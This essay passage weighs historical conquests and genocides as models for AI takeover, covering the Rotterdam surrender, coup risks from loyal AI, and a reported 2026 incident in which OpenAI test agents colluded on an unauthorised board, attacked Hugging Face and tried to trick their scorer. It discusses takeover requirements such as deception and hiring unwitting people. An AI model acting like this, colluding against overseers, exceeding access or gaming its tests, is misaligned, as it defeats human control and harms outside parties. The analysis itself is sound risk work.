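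Germany had invaded on 10 May. Four days later it threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless the city surrendered, and its aircraft destroyed much of the centre while the two sides were still negotiating. Joods Monument's *Bombardment of Rotterdam* puts the dead at over 800, and Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam. The Netherlands surrenders* at around 850. The higher figure of 1,150 includes soldiers. Even with the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting, the dead were well below 0.1 per cent of the population. The Observatory is right that the country surrendered after losing very few of its people.

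However, the ratio leaves out the German army. Germany attacked with infantry divisions, an armoured division, paratroopers and hundreds of aircraft. The Dutch blew up many of the bridges in time and contained some of the paratroopers, but on 12 May German armour reached the bridges at Moerdijk and cut the Dutch heartland off from the main Allied force. By 14 May the Dutch had no fighter aircraft left to protect their cities, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht, The Hague, Haarlem and Amsterdam next.

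General Henri Winkelman, the Dutch commander, surrendered because Germany could obviously bomb other cities as it had bombed Rotterdam, and he could not stop it. He told his troops that he wanted to spare civilians and prevent more bloodshed. In his proclamation, which Osprey Publishing's *The Dutch surrender to Germany* reproduces, he attributed the enemy's victory to its "great superiority of the most modern means". An AI system that began without an army would first have to acquire comparable means of coercion, or win over people who had them.

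The surrender was also incomplete. It excluded the province of Zeeland, where Dutch and French troops held out for a few more days until the Germans bombed Middelburg on 17 May. The Dutch government had fled to London, where it continued the war, and it still held the Dutch East Indies. An AI system trying to take over the world would need many such surrenders, and some governments might refuse after seeing what happened to the first one that surrendered.

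Winkelman also expected that surrender would save lives. Anne Frank House's *Capitulation of the Netherlands* describes many Dutch people as relieved that the tension had eased, although Jews had the most to fear from the occupiers. People may obey a conqueror in return for safety, but they would have no such reason to obey an enemy they knew was planning to kill them. An AI system that meant to kill everyone would therefore have to hide this until resistance was hopeless. So the Observatory's route to extinction depends heavily on deception, which RAND also listed as a requirement.

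### From control to killing

In the online discussion of the reply, a defender of the argument went further, writing that whoever controls a population can order one part to kill the other, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. The defender claimed that historical genocides show this is easy even with simple technology.

The cases partly support this, since the Ottoman and Rwandan governments already ruled the people they set out to kill. But rulers could not always count on officials, as the Germans found in Denmark and the Ottoman government with several of its governors. Even in the Netherlands, the first trains left the transit camp at Westerbork more than two years after Winkelman's surrender.

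The comment also ignores a limit on ordering one part of a population to kill the other. The killers in Rwanda expected to survive, and many hoped to take their victims' land and goods. If the aim were to kill everyone, the last group of killers could not expect to survive or to keep anything they took. An AI system might mislead them for a time, but they would have reason to distrust it after seeing it have everyone else killed.

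The Observatory's point about time is stronger. RAND asked whether an AI system could kill everyone more or less directly, and its answer hardly applies to a ruler that could wait for generations. The invaders who almost wiped out the Moriori had no state supporting them and killed only a minority directly, but they enslaved the survivors and forbade them to have children. A ruler with lasting control over births would not need a large killing organisation.

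But the Moriori were a small people who had no protection from an outside power for more than two decades. Most regimes that committed genocide against larger groups had less time. The Khmer Rouge fell in less than four years, and Nazi Germany lost the war within four years of starting the mass shootings. To hold power for generations, an AI system would need either continued human cooperation or machines that could take people's place.

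### Which jobs machines could take over

The historical undertakings used people for several different kinds of work, and machines are much closer to doing some of them than others.

| Role | Example from the cases | How far AI could replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks and planners | Amsterdam registrars, railway timetablers | Largely, where records are digital |
| Propagandists and recruiters | Rwandan broadcasters and local leaders | Partly, since recruitment often happened in person |
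| Guards and soldiers | Convoy escorts, search parties | Only for some tasks, with people operating the machines |
| Maintenance workers | Railwaymen, farmers | Very little at present |

Clerical work would be the easiest to automate. Amsterdam's clerks compiled their register of Jews by hand, but ordinary software could search a modern population database in seconds. A planning system could also draw up transport schedules, a task that occupied staff at the German railway and Odilo Globocnik's headquarters.

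Replacing these people with software would remove, as well as their labour, the chance that one of them would act on conscience. The organisers had to trust people with information, which allowed Georg Duckwitz to warn the Danes and apparently allowed René Carmille to sabotage the French records. Software might still contain errors, and outsiders might break into it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can already persuade people better than professionals can in a short text conversation, but mass participation in violence may require personal contact. Research by Straus and Rogall suggests that recruitment in Rwanda largely depended on it.

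An AI system could get around this by paying people. The Observatory suggests that it might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whoever it needed. The people it hired would still be participants, but they might not know what they were contributing to, just as Dutch residents in 1941 did not know what their registration forms were for. Such deception works best for routine tasks at an early stage, and would be much harder with an order to shoot a family.

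Guards and soldiers are the hardest to replace. In the pathogen scenario, RAND concluded that an AI system would need either human assistance or "generally capable" robots to act in the physical world. The Observatory answered that such robots might not be far off. Most robots today perform a narrow range of tasks in factories and warehouses that people have arranged to suit them. To search an unfamiliar house or follow someone through a marsh, a robot would have to work in places no one has prepared for it.

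The war in Ukraine gives the best current evidence about machines in combat. Drones cause a large share of the casualties there, and some can steer themselves through the last part of an attack if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. But people operated the machines from a distance, and others had to build, transport and repair them. Fighting this way puts fewer soldiers within reach of the enemy but still requires many people behind the front.

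The scale of extermination would make the shortage of capable robots worse. Henry Morgenthau described 70 gendarmes escorting a convoy of 3,000 Armenians. At that ratio, guarding 8 billion people at once would take nearly 190 million guards. In Rwanda there was about one attacker for every four Tutsi, which for the whole world would mean 2 billion attackers. No planner would choose these methods against all of humanity, so RAND examined threats that can spread without a guard for every group of victims. Past genocides are a poor model for human extinction because an AI system trying to kill large numbers of people could not rely on the labour-intensive methods used in most of the historical cases.

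Taking power and killing everyone differ most in whether an AI system could keep relying on human maintenance workers. A system that only took power could leave people at work in power stations, mines and chip factories, as the Spaniards left Andean farmers in their fields. One that killed everyone would need machines to do the whole chain of work that keeps its computers running, or large enough reserves to last until machines could do it. This would be a huge industrial project, though people might complete much of it for commercial reasons before any takeover began.

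### Soldiers who cannot refuse

AI could change who is able to seize power even if it replaced only some of the people a takeover requires. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a state, including an established democracy. In the past, people planning a coup needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. A leader with an army and administration of loyal AI systems would not need to persuade those people.

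The paper describes two other ways for a small group to gain this kind of power. The head of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to him, so that military robots would pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the best AI systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to get ahead of everybody else.

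The historical cases support the claim that refusal matters. The Serbian reservists who stayed away in the 1990s and the Indian soldiers who mutinied in 1857 deprived their rulers of troops they had counted on. A government with dependable machines would have avoided both problems. But refusal was rarer among people ordered to kill civilians, as in Reserve Police Battalion 101. Replacing human soldiers with machines would remove a check that often failed victims of genocide, although it worked better against unpopular wars.

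Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers design AI systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones among several institutions. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. If this worked, AI systems could refuse more reliably than people do. An officer can threaten a conscript or appeal to his loyalty to his comrades, but neither would necessarily work on a well-designed AI system. However, thousands of copies of one system would probably share any flaw that made them obey. People's responses vary more, so an order that people obey in one province may be refused in the next.

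The paper is about people using AI to seize power, not AI systems seizing it for themselves. An online commenter argued that the first kind of coup would make the second much easier, because the person attempting it would have to trust the AI systems to take power and could not easily have other people supervise them as they did so. The commenter acknowledged that if the systems then handed power to that person, this would be some evidence that they followed orders. Even so, the new ruler would be in a weak position, much like Mir Jafar after the East India Company installed him in Bengal.

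### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. An incident in July, several months after the report came out, showed that AI agents could already do some of these things for several days at a time.

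OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began communicating through an unauthorised message board, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing these events and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

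Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy in which a leading agent assigned jobs to the others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to collect information for the group. People in the historical cases usually wanted more in return, such as promotion, loot or territory. The incident suggests that planning, recruiting and dividing work may not always require people, and that AI agents may cooperate for less than human allies would demand.

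The attack does not show that AI systems are trying to take power. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the most common reason the agents gave for joining it was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The attack took place entirely on computers, so it provides no evidence about whether machines could guard a prisoner or repair a power line. The agents depended throughout on electricity and equipment that people maintained.

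The 700 agents also differed from 700 human recruits. A single unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the activity, so many of the agents were copies with similar training and nearly identical goals. An idea that appealed to one agent could appeal to hundreds of others for the same reason, whereas Cortés had to bargain with separate cities, each of which could leave him. About 500 agents that used the board did not join the attack, but they did not necessarily refuse. Some may never have seen the relevant messages or may have been busy cheating in other ways.

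The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion spread. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that its own systems remained compromised after 13 July.
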